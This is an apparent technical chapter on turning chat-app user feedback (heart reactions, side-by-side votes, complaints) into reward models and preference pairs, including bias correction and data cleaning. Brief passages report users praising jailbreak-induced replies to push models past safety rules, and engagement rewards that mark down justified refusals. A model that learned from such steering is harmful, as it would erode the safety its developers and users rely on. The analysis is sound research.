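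The test set was 5,000 conversations more recent than any in the training data. A randomly chosen reply with a heart outscored a randomly chosen reply without one 85% of the time. This measure, called AUROC, doesn't depend on how rare hearts are, but the two replies usually come from different conversations, so recognising affectionate chats would also raise the figure. The correlation between score and reply length was only 0.10, which suggests the model wasn't simply rewarding long replies.

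A more persuasive test used ten earlier versions of the chat model, none of which Meta had trained directly to earn hearts. The researchers had each version answer the same 10,000 prompts, averaged its P[Love] scores, and compared the averages with changes in the rate of heart reactions measured in live A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, and differences in topic can't explain it because every version answered the same prompts. With only ten versions, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the relationship is strong but its exact size is uncertain.

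The researchers concluded that they could use the P[Love] score to block a release that would lower the rate at which users give hearts. They also found that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones and sometimes marked down justified refusals, so a high score shows little beyond the fact that users are likely to give hearts. The correlation also does not show that the score stays accurate once a developer trains a policy to raise it.

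### Correcting for the extra hearts

A model trained on data with 10% hearts overestimates the chance of a heart in live traffic, where the share is 0.1%. If the developer samples at random within the replies with hearts and within those without, the added hearts multiply the odds for every reply by the same factor:

$$\frac{0.1/0.9}{0.001/0.999} \approx 111$$

On the log-odds scale, multiplying by 111 means adding a constant:

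$$\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} - \ln\frac{0.001}{0.999} \approx -2.20 + 6.91 = 4.71$$

To recover the live probability, a developer subtracts 4.71 from *u* before applying σ.

| Probability from the trained model | Probability in live traffic |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% |
| 30% | 0.38% |
| 50% | 0.89% |
| 90% | 7.5% |

The correction never changes the order of the replies, so it makes no difference to a developer who only uses this score to pick the best of four. It matters when the developer adds the probability to another reward. Suppose the sandbank story has an uncorrected probability of 0.30 and the driving tips 0.10, while the tips score 0.02 higher on a helpfulness reward. With a weight of 0.3 on the heart probability, the story gains 0.06 relative to the tips and has the higher total. After the correction, it gains less than 0.001, and the tips have the higher total. The correction makes the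 gap between 10% and 30% about 70 times smaller but the gap between 50% and 90% only about six times smaller, so no single change of weight would have the same effect.

Adding the log-odds instead of the probability avoids most of this, because subtracting 4.71 from every reply's log-odds doesn't change the differences between replies. A fixed cut-off, such as a minimum score for keeping a reply, would still need adjusting.

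Han and colleagues report an average P[Love] score of 0.022 for their baseline chat model, more than 20 times the rate of heart reactions in live use, which suggests they used uncorrected scores. However, they did not add the heart, helpfulness and safety scores together for each reply, because they trained the policy on each with a separate set of prompts.

### Votes inside a conversation

Companies collect votes by occasionally showing users two replies instead of one. Google does this in AI Studio, its site for trying out models, to learn which outputs people find most helpful. Lambert reproduces an example from ChatGPT in which the two replies have almost the same content, so a vote between them would be nearly random. He notes that some companies may use such votes only to compare models, not to train them.

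Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how Scale collects side-by-side votes in a chat app where registered users can talk to many companies' models. The app occasionally invites a user to compare two replies, and the user can decline before seeing either. One reply comes from the model the user was already talking to and the other from another model. Both appear at the same time with the models' names hidden, and the user picks left, right, "both good" or "both bad". The conversation then continues from the winning reply, or from the original model's reply after a tie.

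The Bradley–Terry model has no place for a tie. Scale AI counts one as half a win for each side, which pulls the two scores together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_1-r_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_2-r_1)$$

The loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, whether both replies were excellent or both were terrible. To keep that difference, a developer can also store "both good" votes as two positive single-reply labels and "both bad" votes as two negative ones. These negative labels are better than those inferred from missing hearts, because the user has judged the replies.

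Votes inside a product still come from a particular set of people. In Scale's app, 89% of users had a college degree and the median age was 31. People who voted fewer than 20 times cast 95% of all votes, so heavy users had less influence than they might in a companion app's logs.

### Public collections of votes

Developers without a large app can use votes from public websites called arenas, where visitors write a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and pick one. The best known began as Chatbot Arena, run by the research group LMSYS (2023), which released 33,000 conversations with votes within three months of the site's launch. Its successor organisation, LMArena (2025), released another 140,000, with the same four outcomes that Scale records. These voters judge replies to their own prompts, whereas InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged replies to other people's.

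Many of the votes are not independent. After each vote, the LMArena site draws two new models and gives both the winning reply as context, so a visitor can continue the same conversation. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, but one session contained 118. Later votes partly depend on how well a model continues a conversation that another model began. Google's Gemini models won less often in later rounds. LMArena examined two of them more closely and found a smaller drop when the previous winner was also a Gemini model.

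Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the French government's arena has collected more than 250,000 votes on whole conversations, along with reactions to individual messages. A developer could use these to test whether reactions and votes from the same conversations favour the same replies. Visitors don't need an account, which makes it easy to take part but hard to find out who the participants are. Natural science, technology and education account for about a third of prompts, perhaps because many schools use the site.

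These collections are a weak substitute for an app's own votes when the goal is to train one dialogue model. They mostly compare different companies' models, and a reward model can learn to recognise a popular company's style. During PPO, the reward model has to rank several replies from a single policy, which usually differ much less. Lambert considers preference data more robust when it comes from a model closely related to the one in training. Licences also restrict use. The terms of compar:IA allow people to analyse replies from proprietary models but not to train on them.

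### Position and style

Side-by-side votes avoid the bias towards the newest reply found in regenerations, but a voter may still favour one side of the screen. The usual remedy is to randomise the replies' positions, as *Copilot Arena* (2025) did when it showed programmers two code suggestions. Careless votes remain, but they are spread evenly between the models, so they act as noise and shrink the gaps between scores. For one analysis of the Copilot Arena logs, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) kept only votes for the second suggestion, since a programmer might accept the first without reading the other.

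*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examined 137,293 French-language votes from compar:IA and found that the model labelled A won 49.94% of them, which is indistinguishable from chance.

Appearance had a clearer effect. In the Scale data, a reply 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Replies that took longer to load also won more often, perhaps because users took the delay as a sign of thought. In Copilot Arena, however, programmers were less likely to accept either suggestion when the slower of the two took longer to arrive.

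Raw comparisons like these mix the style of a reply with the quality of the model that wrote it. In 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) separated them by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model, a method called style control. In the version that Zilinskas and colleagues used,

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta f\Big)$$

where β is a model's overall strength, Δ*f* is the difference between the two replies in some feature *f*, such as length, and γ*<sub>f</sub>* is how strongly that feature goes with winning. With formatting features alone in the model, a difference of one standard deviation in bold text went with 19% higher odds of winning. After the researchers added length and language features, the figure fell to 11%, because long replies also tend to contain more bold text. Length itself went with 8.3% higher odds and a more varied vocabulary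 with 16.8%. Between two otherwise evenly matched replies, these three effects amount to win rates of about 53%, 52% and 54%.

Small effects on single votes add up over a ranking. When the ranking was adjusted for all the features, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. But Zilinskas and colleagues did not find that the adjusted ranking agreed better with independent tests of capability. A longer reply may win because it is more complete, and a varied vocabulary may be good writing. Removing everything correlated with style could therefore remove some of what users were right to reward.

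Style may matter less in companion chat, where replies are short and contain little formatting. In *SocialArena* (2026), annotators compared role-play replies and had to justify each choice. The winner was the longer reply in only 51% of comparisons, with a median difference of three tokens. The annotators chose the second option somewhat more often than the first, 43.6% against 39.2%, with the rest presumably ties. Because they followed detailed criteria, the result is only a rough guide to which reply Mara would pick if her app showed her two from Orla.

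## Synthetic preference data built from users' complaints

To turn Mara's complaint about Orla's memory into a preference pair, a developer needs a prompt (the conversation so far), two replies and a judgment of which reply is better. A model can produce any of these. In the pair based on Mara's complaint, only the better reply is synthetic. The conversation is real, the worse reply is Orla's actual question about whether Mara had brothers or sisters, and the judgment comes from her complaint. In the most synthetic case, a model invents the user and the conversation, writes both replies and picks the better one, so users contribute only the idea for the fault.

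Synthetic prompts may be unlike anything real users write. Synthetic replies may differ from each other in ways the developer didn't intend, and a synthetic preference label may reflect a judge model's preferences instead of a user's.

### Complaints in the next message

Few users open a feedback box, but many correct the model in their next message, for example by writing "I already told you about my brother". In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o labelled 26.5% of the messages as repeated requests that also told the model what to change, and only 1.3% as praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were corrections.

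That count is generous because it includes people who only added a detail to their request. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied a narrower test to 148,715 WildChat conversations. They had GPT-4o look for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. GPT-4o found dissatisfaction in about 9% of the conversations.

Models can also miss complaints or flag messages that contain none. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi hand-labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations and compared their labels with GPT-4o-mini's. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models probably do better, but a developer should measure the error rates on the app's own logs. A missed complaint matters little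 when there are thousands of others, but a false alarm produces a preference pair that corrects a fault the user never complained about.

Training a model on users' praise is riskier than training it on their complaints. Liu and colleagues studied logs from a site where people test models and found that many of the praised replies were responses to attempts to get the model to break its safety rules. Users praised these replies to encourage the model to continue.

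### From a complaint to a criterion

Other users will have worded Mara's complaint differently. One might write that Orla has the memory of a goldfish, another that she asked for his name twice. The developer groups such complaints and names the fault they share, which here is asking for information the user has already given.

Grouping also helps remove preferences specific to one user. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The correction is reasonable, but a model trained on it might offer vegan recipes to everyone. They used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each piece of negative feedback would apply to anyone who asked the same question, and kept only the 47.9% classified as applying. A human annotator checked 165 of these classifications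 and agreed with 86%.

Next, the developer has to find out whether the model ignored Mara's opening message or no longer had it. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and apps often drop the oldest messages. If the app had dropped Mara's opening message, Orla had no information about the brother, and a pair that rewards mentioning him would teach the model to invent facts about users. The remedy would then be a longer input or a stored summary.

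The developer can now write a criterion narrow enough to check: if the user has stated a fact in the visible conversation, the reply must not ask for it again or contradict it. Orla doesn't have to mention the brother, but she can't reply as if she had never heard of him.

The developer collects prompts by searching the logs for conversations with the same fault. A model can write more prompts, placing a fact such as a job or a nut allergy at various distances from the point where it matters. For Mara's conversation, the faulty reply ends by asking whether she has any brothers or sisters. The corrected reply has the same length and tone but ends by asking whether she has told her brother about the test. A judge model then checks both replies against the criterion, and the developer discards the pair if the faulty reply passes, the corrected one fails, or the correction made the reply worse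 in another way.

The final test uses conversations that were not used in training. Shi and colleagues also kept the users separate, so no one's conversations appeared in both the training and test data. For Orla, the test should include kinds of facts that the training pairs never mention, because a model that has learned to bring up brothers may still fail to account for the nut allergy.

### Four ways to produce the pair

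| Method | Worse reply | Better reply | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting from the user's correction | The logged reply | A rewrite by a model that has read the correction | The user's complaint |
| Opposing instructions | Written under an instruction to show the fault | Written under an instruction to avoid it | The instructions |
| Critique against a principle | The model's first draft | The model's revision | The principle |
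| Ranking by an AI judge | A low-scoring sample | A high-scoring sample | The judge's scores |

Shi and colleagues used users' corrections to build preference pairs. They had GPT-4o summarise what the user had wanted, such as shorter answers, and write a new reply with that summary as an instruction. They paired this reply, as the preferred response, with the one that had provoked the complaint. Because some users want harmful things, the researchers also added an instruction that the response should be safe.

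Reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD) obtains both replies from the same model. The developer instructs it to play Orla once as someone who listens closely and once as someone who forgets what she hears. The instructions determine which reply is labelled as better, so the developer doesn't need a judge, but the label is wrong when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, relies on written principles. The model drafts a reply, criticises the draft against a principle and revises it. A developer can treat the draft and the revision as a preference pair. Anthropic used the revisions for supervised fine-tuning and created its preference pairs in a later stage, in which a model chose between two replies according to a principle.

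With a judge, the developer can also use requests that drew no complaint. In one of their methods, Jin and colleagues generated 64 replies to each request, scored them with a reward model that also read a summary of the user's past preferences, and paired the highest-scoring reply with the lowest. This method is better for general improvement than for fixing a particular error, because if none of the 64 replies contains the error of forgetting the brother, the pair has no information about that error.

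### How much the user's words add

In 2024, Shi and colleagues built 20,281 preference pairs from users' corrections and used them to train three small open models, first with SFT on the better replies and then with DPO. For one of the models, Phi 3, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of general requests, rose from 24.3% to 34.9%.

A control dataset without any user feedback did almost as well. GPT-4o wrote two replies to each of 20,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and chose the better one. Phi 3 trained on these pairs reached 32.5%. Qwen 2 scored slightly higher with the control data (40.6%) than with the feedback-based data (39.4%). Most of the improvement on this test therefore seems to come from GPT-4o's writing and judgement, and only a little from users' complaints.

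Jin and colleagues made a closer comparison by having Llama 3.1 8B replace unsatisfactory replies, either after reading the user's correction or by starting again without it. They then trained the same model on each set of preference pairs with DPO. OpenAI's o3 compared the trained models' replies with ChatGPT's original ones, judging them as the user might.

| Model | Win rate against ChatGPT's replies | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted |
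|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Trained on replies written from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Trained on rewrites guided by users | 52.0% | 35.2% |

The model gained 13.8 points without the corrections and another 5.7 with them, but the corrections made almost no difference on AlpacaEval 2. These results may understate the corrections' value. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers replaced its replies with new ones from Llama, so some users' corrections may have addressed faults that the new replies didn't have.

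Most of the gain from the corrections depended on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded every rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, then applied a second filter for overall quality. In their ablation, the pairs improved the user-based result by 23.4 points with filtering and by 2.5 points without it.

Liu and colleagues found that corrections can even do harm. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had criticised, with or without access to the criticism, and then trained two older models on the rewrites by SFT. With WildChat data, using the criticism raised Vicuna-7B's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. But it lowered the model's score on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, from 28.0 to 23.4. Mistral-7B's WildBench score fell from 51.7 to 31.8.

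One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. Training on the vegan recipe would have this effect, because a reply that adds an unrequested restriction is better for the user who later asked for it and worse for nearly everyone else. They didn't filter out such personal wishes, and SFT on the rewrites didn't use the faulty replies as a contrast. Their result is a good reason not to train on every correction, but it is weaker evidence about pairs built around a fault that many users share.

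### What AI judges overlook

Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare the two kinds of rewrite. The rewrite that used the feedback won 19% of comparisons when the model had only the user's original request as context, and 48% when it also had the feedback.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that judges like this one hide the value of feedback because they do not detect the repair. To test this, they took replies by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult technical questions and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each, for instance by reversing cause and effect or removing an essential detail. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 Flash then tried to improve the damaged replies. Qwen3-8B fixed 78% of the errors with feedback explaining how to fix them and 43% without feedback. Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger model, fixed 96% with feedback and 86% without.

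Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged the improved replies side by side. In cases where Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the error only with the help of feedback, leaving one reply repaired and the other still wrong, the judge chose the repaired reply just 54.6% of the time. In real conversations the figure was 34%, but this is less certain because human annotators often disagreed with the automatic check that decided which replies were repaired.

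One cause is that, without feedback, the improving model changed tone and layout more and content less, and the judge tended to reward these stylistic changes. Another is that models are worse at judging errors they can't fix themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's replies, it chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to fix the same error unaided, and in 72.2% where it had needed feedback.

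Yet a judge comparing o3's original replies with the damaged versions chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. Each original and its damaged version were identical except for the planted error, whereas two separately improved replies also differ in wording, structure and length. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the 54.6% comes from the errors that were hardest to fix, but it suggests that a judge is far more reliable when the error is the only difference between the replies.

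Telling the judge what to look for also helps. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a checklist of the user's wishes, it preferred the GPT-4o reply written to satisfy them in over 70% of pairs. Without the checklist, it often chose the other reply. For Orla, the developer can quote the sentence in which Mara mentions her brother and ask the judge whether each reply takes it into account. A separate comparison should check general quality, because a reply can take the brother into account and still be dull or unkind.

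The verdicts are uncertain even with a checklist. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 57% of the checklist comparisons, and the experts agreed with one another on only 63%.

### Pairs that differ in too much

In the main WildFeedback dataset, ChatGPT models from 2023 and early 2024 wrote the worse replies and the newer GPT-4o wrote the better ones. As with users' edits, a reward model could learn to recognise who wrote a reply instead of what improved it. Shi and colleagues also made versions in which a single model wrote both replies, one with the user's wishes as an instruction and one without. The small models they used followed those wishes only about half the time. After the failures were discarded, between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs remained for each model.

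A short derivation shows what a reward model learns from pairs like these. Let π₊ be the process that writes the better replies and π₋ the one that writes the worse. Given two replies to the same prompt, one from each process, the chance that *y*₁ is the better one is, by Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\pi_+(y_1)\,\pi_-(y_2)}{\pi_+(y_1)\,\pi_-(y_2)+\pi_+(y_2)\,\pi_-(y_1)} = \sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big), \qquad r(y)=\log\frac{\pi_+(y)}{\pi_-(y)}$$

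This is the Bradley–Terry model with a particular score *r*, as Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLVF*. The ideal reward model scores a reply by how much more likely the better process was to produce it than the worse one. Any difference between the two processes' replies therefore affects the score, whether or not a user complained about it.

Suppose 90% of the corrected Orla replies and 10% of the faulty ones take the brother into account. Suppose also that 60% of the corrected replies and 20% of the faulty ones open with Mara's name, because the instruction to remember her made the model's replies more personal. If the two features are independent, taking the brother into account raises the reward model's score by ln 9 − ln(1/9), or 4.39, and opening with her name raises it by ln 3 − ln(1/2), or 1.79. Opening with her name would therefore add about 40% as much to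 the score as correcting the fault, and the policy can do it in every message.

To reduce this problem, Nie and colleagues discard pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis. A stricter approach is to write one good reply and then change only what is needed to introduce the fault, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did with their planted errors. When people checked samples of the damaged replies, 92% of those to technical questions were clearly wrong, but only 59% of those to creative writing requests were. Changing a detail in a story often just produces a different story, so this approach may be harder to use in a companion app. The memory fault is easier to plant, because the reply can be checked against Mara's earlier message.

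Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid the problem by not building a pair at all. Their method takes the logged reply *y* and the user's next message *o*, and asks how probable each token of the reply would have been if the model had read that message in advance:

$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

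If *A<sub>i</sub>* is negative, training makes the token less probable, and if it is positive, more probable. If Mara had complained in the chat itself, the probability of the word "brothers" in Orla's question might drop from 0.20 to 0.02, which gives an *A<sub>i</sub>* of −2.30, while the probabilities of the other words in the reply would barely change. In the examples examined, an unrelated next message gave values near zero.

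Training on 14,000 conversations selected by Shi and colleagues modestly improved Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2, from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on a random sample from WildChat raised it to 50.7% but slightly lowered the model's score on technical questions. The researchers cut long conversations to the last five messages, so a model would be trained on Mara's complaint but not on the message about her brother. It could learn to stop asking about siblings, but not to remember them. They also warn that the method can't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

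### Corrections that spread too far

Even a clean set of pairs can teach a model to use a desired behaviour where it doesn't belong. After training on hundreds of replies that recall a stated fact, Orla might mention Mara's brother when Mara asks how a ferry's engine works. Stephan and colleagues call this overgeneralisation and studied it with 100 short instructions that apply only in some situations, such as answering specific Python questions with code alone.

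Their method, C3PO, starts with three sets of prompts. In-scope prompts are those the correction should apply to. Near-scope prompts look similar but shouldn't trigger it, such as a question about C++ libraries. Out-of-scope prompts are unrelated to it. For Orla, a near-scope conversation might involve a new user talking about families in general. She has no information about that user's relatives yet, so asking about brothers and sisters is sensible.

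The model first answers every prompt as it normally would. For in-scope prompts only, it also revises its answer to follow the correction, and each answer and revision form a preference pair. The training loss then has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in-scope}) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{out-of-scope}) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near-scope})$$

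The DPO term trains the model to apply the correction, and the two SFT terms train it to keep giving its old answers everywhere else. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly it is trained to keep those answers.

Stephan and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, using GPT-4 and simple rules to measure how well replies followed each instruction. In the table, higher scores are better in the middle column and lower scores are better in the right column.

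| Method | Follows the correction where it applies | Changes behaviour where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction placed in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| SFT on the revised replies | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| DPO on the in-scope pairs alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

DPO on the pairs alone was the worst method on both counts. C3PO used the same pairs but did better because it also used examples of when to leave a reply alone. GPT-4 graded most of the replies and also wrote the in-scope and near-scope prompts, which may miss some borderline cases that occur in real conversations.

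C3PO's extra terms act directly on the policy. A developer using PPO could pursue the same aim by adding pairs to the reward model's training data in which an ordinary answer about the engine is preferred to one that needlessly mentions the brother. Stephan and colleagues did not test this. The KL penalty is only a partial substitute because it limits change in every conversation, including those that need the repair.

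### Repairs in Meta's social chats

Nie and colleagues describe several targeted fixes to the model behind Meta's chat characters. One was needed because the model kept answering Hindi messages in English or adding unrequested English translations. The team collected failures from live traffic and used them to build SFT and DPO datasets. They also found that their reward model favoured English replies to Hindi messages, so they gathered extra preference pairs to correct it. If they had changed only the policy, reinforcement learning could have brought the fault back.

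On a hard set of test prompts, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations from 64.4% to 1.1%. Both faults are easy to define and check. Nie and colleagues don't separate the effects of the three kinds of data or specify whether people or models wrote the pairs, so the result is better evidence for targeted data in general than for synthetic pairs.

The team handled overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" differently, by writing a linter, a program that searches text for set patterns. They used it to remove or thin out the phrases in the SFT data and in the conversations used as prompts for reinforcement learning. The phrases became 60% less common in live traffic. The team does not mention using preference data for this repair.

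An experiment with emojis shows why the prompts had to be cleaned. The researchers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model read, so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, because the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Orla's memory could have the same problem. If the logged conversations used as prompts are full of her repeated questions, the policy may keep asking them even after the reward model has learned to give them lower scores.

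## Cleaning user data before training on it

Some of the labels in a chat log are wrong. A user may vote by accident while scrolling, or vote for a reply they have only half read. Random mistakes like these average out with enough data, but a consistent bias doesn't.

### Random error and consistent bias

Suppose users would prefer the sandbank story to the driving tips 80% of the time, and accidental taps flip one label in five, whichever reply it favours. The story then wins in the log with probability

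$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores is the log-odds that one beats the other, so the gap shrinks from ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75, but the story still scores higher. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped, a true preference *p* becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*, which stays on the same side of 50% as *p* when ε is below one half.

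Flipped labels shrink large reward gaps the most. At a flip rate of 20%, a 99% preference appears as 79% in the data, and the gap in log-odds falls from 4.60 to 1.35, so a reward model may rate a disastrous reply as only somewhat worse than a mediocre one. Detecting a slight preference also takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, where ε is the flip rate, or about 2.8 times as many at 20%.

Now suppose the labels contain no random errors, but users tend to vote for the longer reply. They would prefer the story 60% of the time on its merits, which gives it a lead of 0.41. The driving tips are longer, and their length adds 0.8 to their score, so they lead by 0.39 and win about 60% of the votes. Collecting a million more votes would only give a more precise measurement of the wrong order. The advantage of the newest reply in a series of regenerations is a bias of this kind.

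The rater's own state could also bias the data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that raters under sustained strain may favour replies that validate them over replies they would endorse on reflection. The paper offers a plan for auditing this hypothesis but does not measure the effect. In a companion app, it could plausibly occur when Mara rates Orla's replies on the evening she failed her test.

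Some labels don't record a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people forced to choose when they are unsure may give meaningless answers, and that people in a hurry judge by superficial features. One suggested remedy is to add an "unsure" button and track how often people press it, since heavy use may point to ambiguous items.

### How Meta curates its traffic

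Meta's chat characters get far more traffic than Nie and colleagues can train on, so they have to choose what to keep. They screen for privacy and safety first. Models and fixed rules search for high-risk identifiers to keep identifying details away from annotators and out of the training data, and classifiers check the sampled conversations for safety.

The next step removes near-duplicate prompts. A language model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and the pipeline prunes prompts whose embeddings are too close together. The developers then sample from different groups of conversations so that the mix matches either live traffic or targets they have set.

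| Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| At least 10% of samples are first-turn conversations | Improve first impressions |
| No character supplies more than 3% of conversations | Stop popular characters from dominating |
| Balance by region and language | Cover the whole user population |
| Balance by the purpose of the conversation | Match what people use the characters for |
| Balance short and long conversations | Serve newcomers as well as devoted users |
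| Limit differences in length and emoji count within a preference pair | Keep the reward model from learning superficial features |

If Orla accounted for 12% of traffic, a sample of 100,000 conversations would contain 12,000 of hers, and the cap would keep 3,000. But the published rules include no cap per user, so someone who chats with fifty characters could still supply a large share of the data.

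The 10% floor is a decision about what the product should do well, not a correction of errors. Removing near-duplicates makes common requests rarer than they are in real use, which is one reason to rebalance the sample afterwards.

Nie and colleagues also compare how often features appear in chosen and rejected replies. If the phrase "I feel like" appeared in 12% of chosen replies and 4% of rejected ones, they would have a reason to investigate before the reward model learned to score it higher. The check covers only features someone thought to count, and some biases emerge only once a policy trains against the reward.

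### When annotators disagree

A developer could try to remove noise by keeping only the labels that several people agree on. Nie and colleagues tested this by taking pairs of replies from user traffic and having three trained annotators, rather than users of the product, judge each pair.

The researchers made three training sets from these judgments. The first contained only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed. The second contained every label, including conflicting ones, and the third contained one randomly chosen label per pair. On each set, they trained a pointwise reward model, which scores each reply alone, and a pairwise reward model, which reads both replies together. The table shows how often each model picked the preferred reply.

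| Training labels | Pointwise, single-label test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, single-label test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

The choice of training labels hardly mattered, as the three versions of each model scored within a point of one another on the unanimous test pairs. The choice of test set mattered much more. Training improved the pointwise models by about four points on unanimous pairs but by almost nothing on the single-label test. The pairwise models gained five to six points on unanimous pairs and only 1.5 to 2.4 on the single-label test.

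Noisy test labels make progress harder to measure because they mark good predictions as wrong. If annotators split two to one, a randomly drawn label comes from the minority a third of the time, so a model that always sides with the majority scores only 67% on such pairs. With a limited budget, a developer should therefore collect one label per pair for training and collect repeated judgments only for the test set. Nie and colleagues say that this approach worked for engagement, which is subjective, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

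Filtering for agreement leaves in any bias that the annotators share. Three people who all like long replies will agree most readily when one reply is much longer. Annotators can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports surveys of representative samples in five countries, in which people chose between replies that expressed different values in response to everyday requests. Preferences varied widely within every country, so discarding split votes can remove real differences in taste.

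An app's logs rarely allow the experiment. Only Mara has seen her conversation with Orla, so there is no second user's vote to compare with hers.

### Letting models find the bad labels

Models can provide a second judgement of a preference when the data contains only one. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 automatic methods of cleaning preference data on four public datasets. For each method, they trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the cleaned data and used GPT-4o to judge its replies against those of the same model trained on the original data.

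The most consistent method scored every pair with six public reward models and removed the pair if more than half of them scored the rejected reply higher. The resulting model won or tied in 65% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. Flipping the suspect labels instead of removing the pairs gave 50% to 70%, and using GPT-4o alone to identify mislabelled pairs for removal gave 47% to 73%. Because these figures include ties, two equally good models would each score above 50%.

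Flipping did worse partly because many of the suspect pairs had poor prompts rather than wrong labels. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs and found many such prompts, including vague questions and requests for product descriptions without any product information. Both replies to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, so swapping the labels doesn't help.

A companion app shouldn't copy this method without checking what it removes. Some of the prompts Yeh and Li considered poor were simple greetings, but many conversations with Orla begin that way, and Meta reserves a tenth of its sample for first turns. Reward models may also outvote users whose preferences are common among people but rarely reflected in models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested 21 language models on the same everyday requests and found that in English nearly all of them leaned towards the same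 values, while people's preferences varied widely.

Nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so Yeh and Li couldn't count how many correct ones each method removed. A developer who uses a model to clean user data should read a sample of the discarded pairs, sorted by language and type of conversation, to see whose preferences the model is removing.

### Filtering labels that punish refusals

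Han and colleagues tried a narrower filter on Meta's heart reactions. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model gave lower scores to some justified refusals. They used a small safety classifier to filter out training data that worked against safety in this way, but the bias barely changed. They then left the data largely unfiltered, partly to avoid introducing new biases, and relied on a separate safety reward to protect refusals.

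One likely reason for the weak result is that cleaning removes bad examples without adding good ones. The reward model still trains on few refusals that received a heart, and it may score refusals without one as low as any other disappointing reply.

A more aggressive filter could have the opposite effect. Suppose the log contains 10,000 justified refusals, two of which received a heart, a rate of 0.02%. If the developer deletes 9,000 of the refusals without a heart, the rate among the remaining 1,000 rises to 0.2%. That is twice the average for all replies, so the reward model may learn that refusing pleases people. To avoid this, the developer can remove all refusals from the heart data and score them with the safety reward instead.

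### Careless and malicious raters

Users who vote at random add harmless noise. If a tenth of all votes are random, half of those will pick the right reply anyway, so the flip rate is only 5%, and a true preference of 80% appears as 77%. Users who give every reply a thumbs-up reveal nothing about which replies are better, but they raise the scores of the topics they like to discuss. A developer can give less weight to accounts whose ratings never vary.

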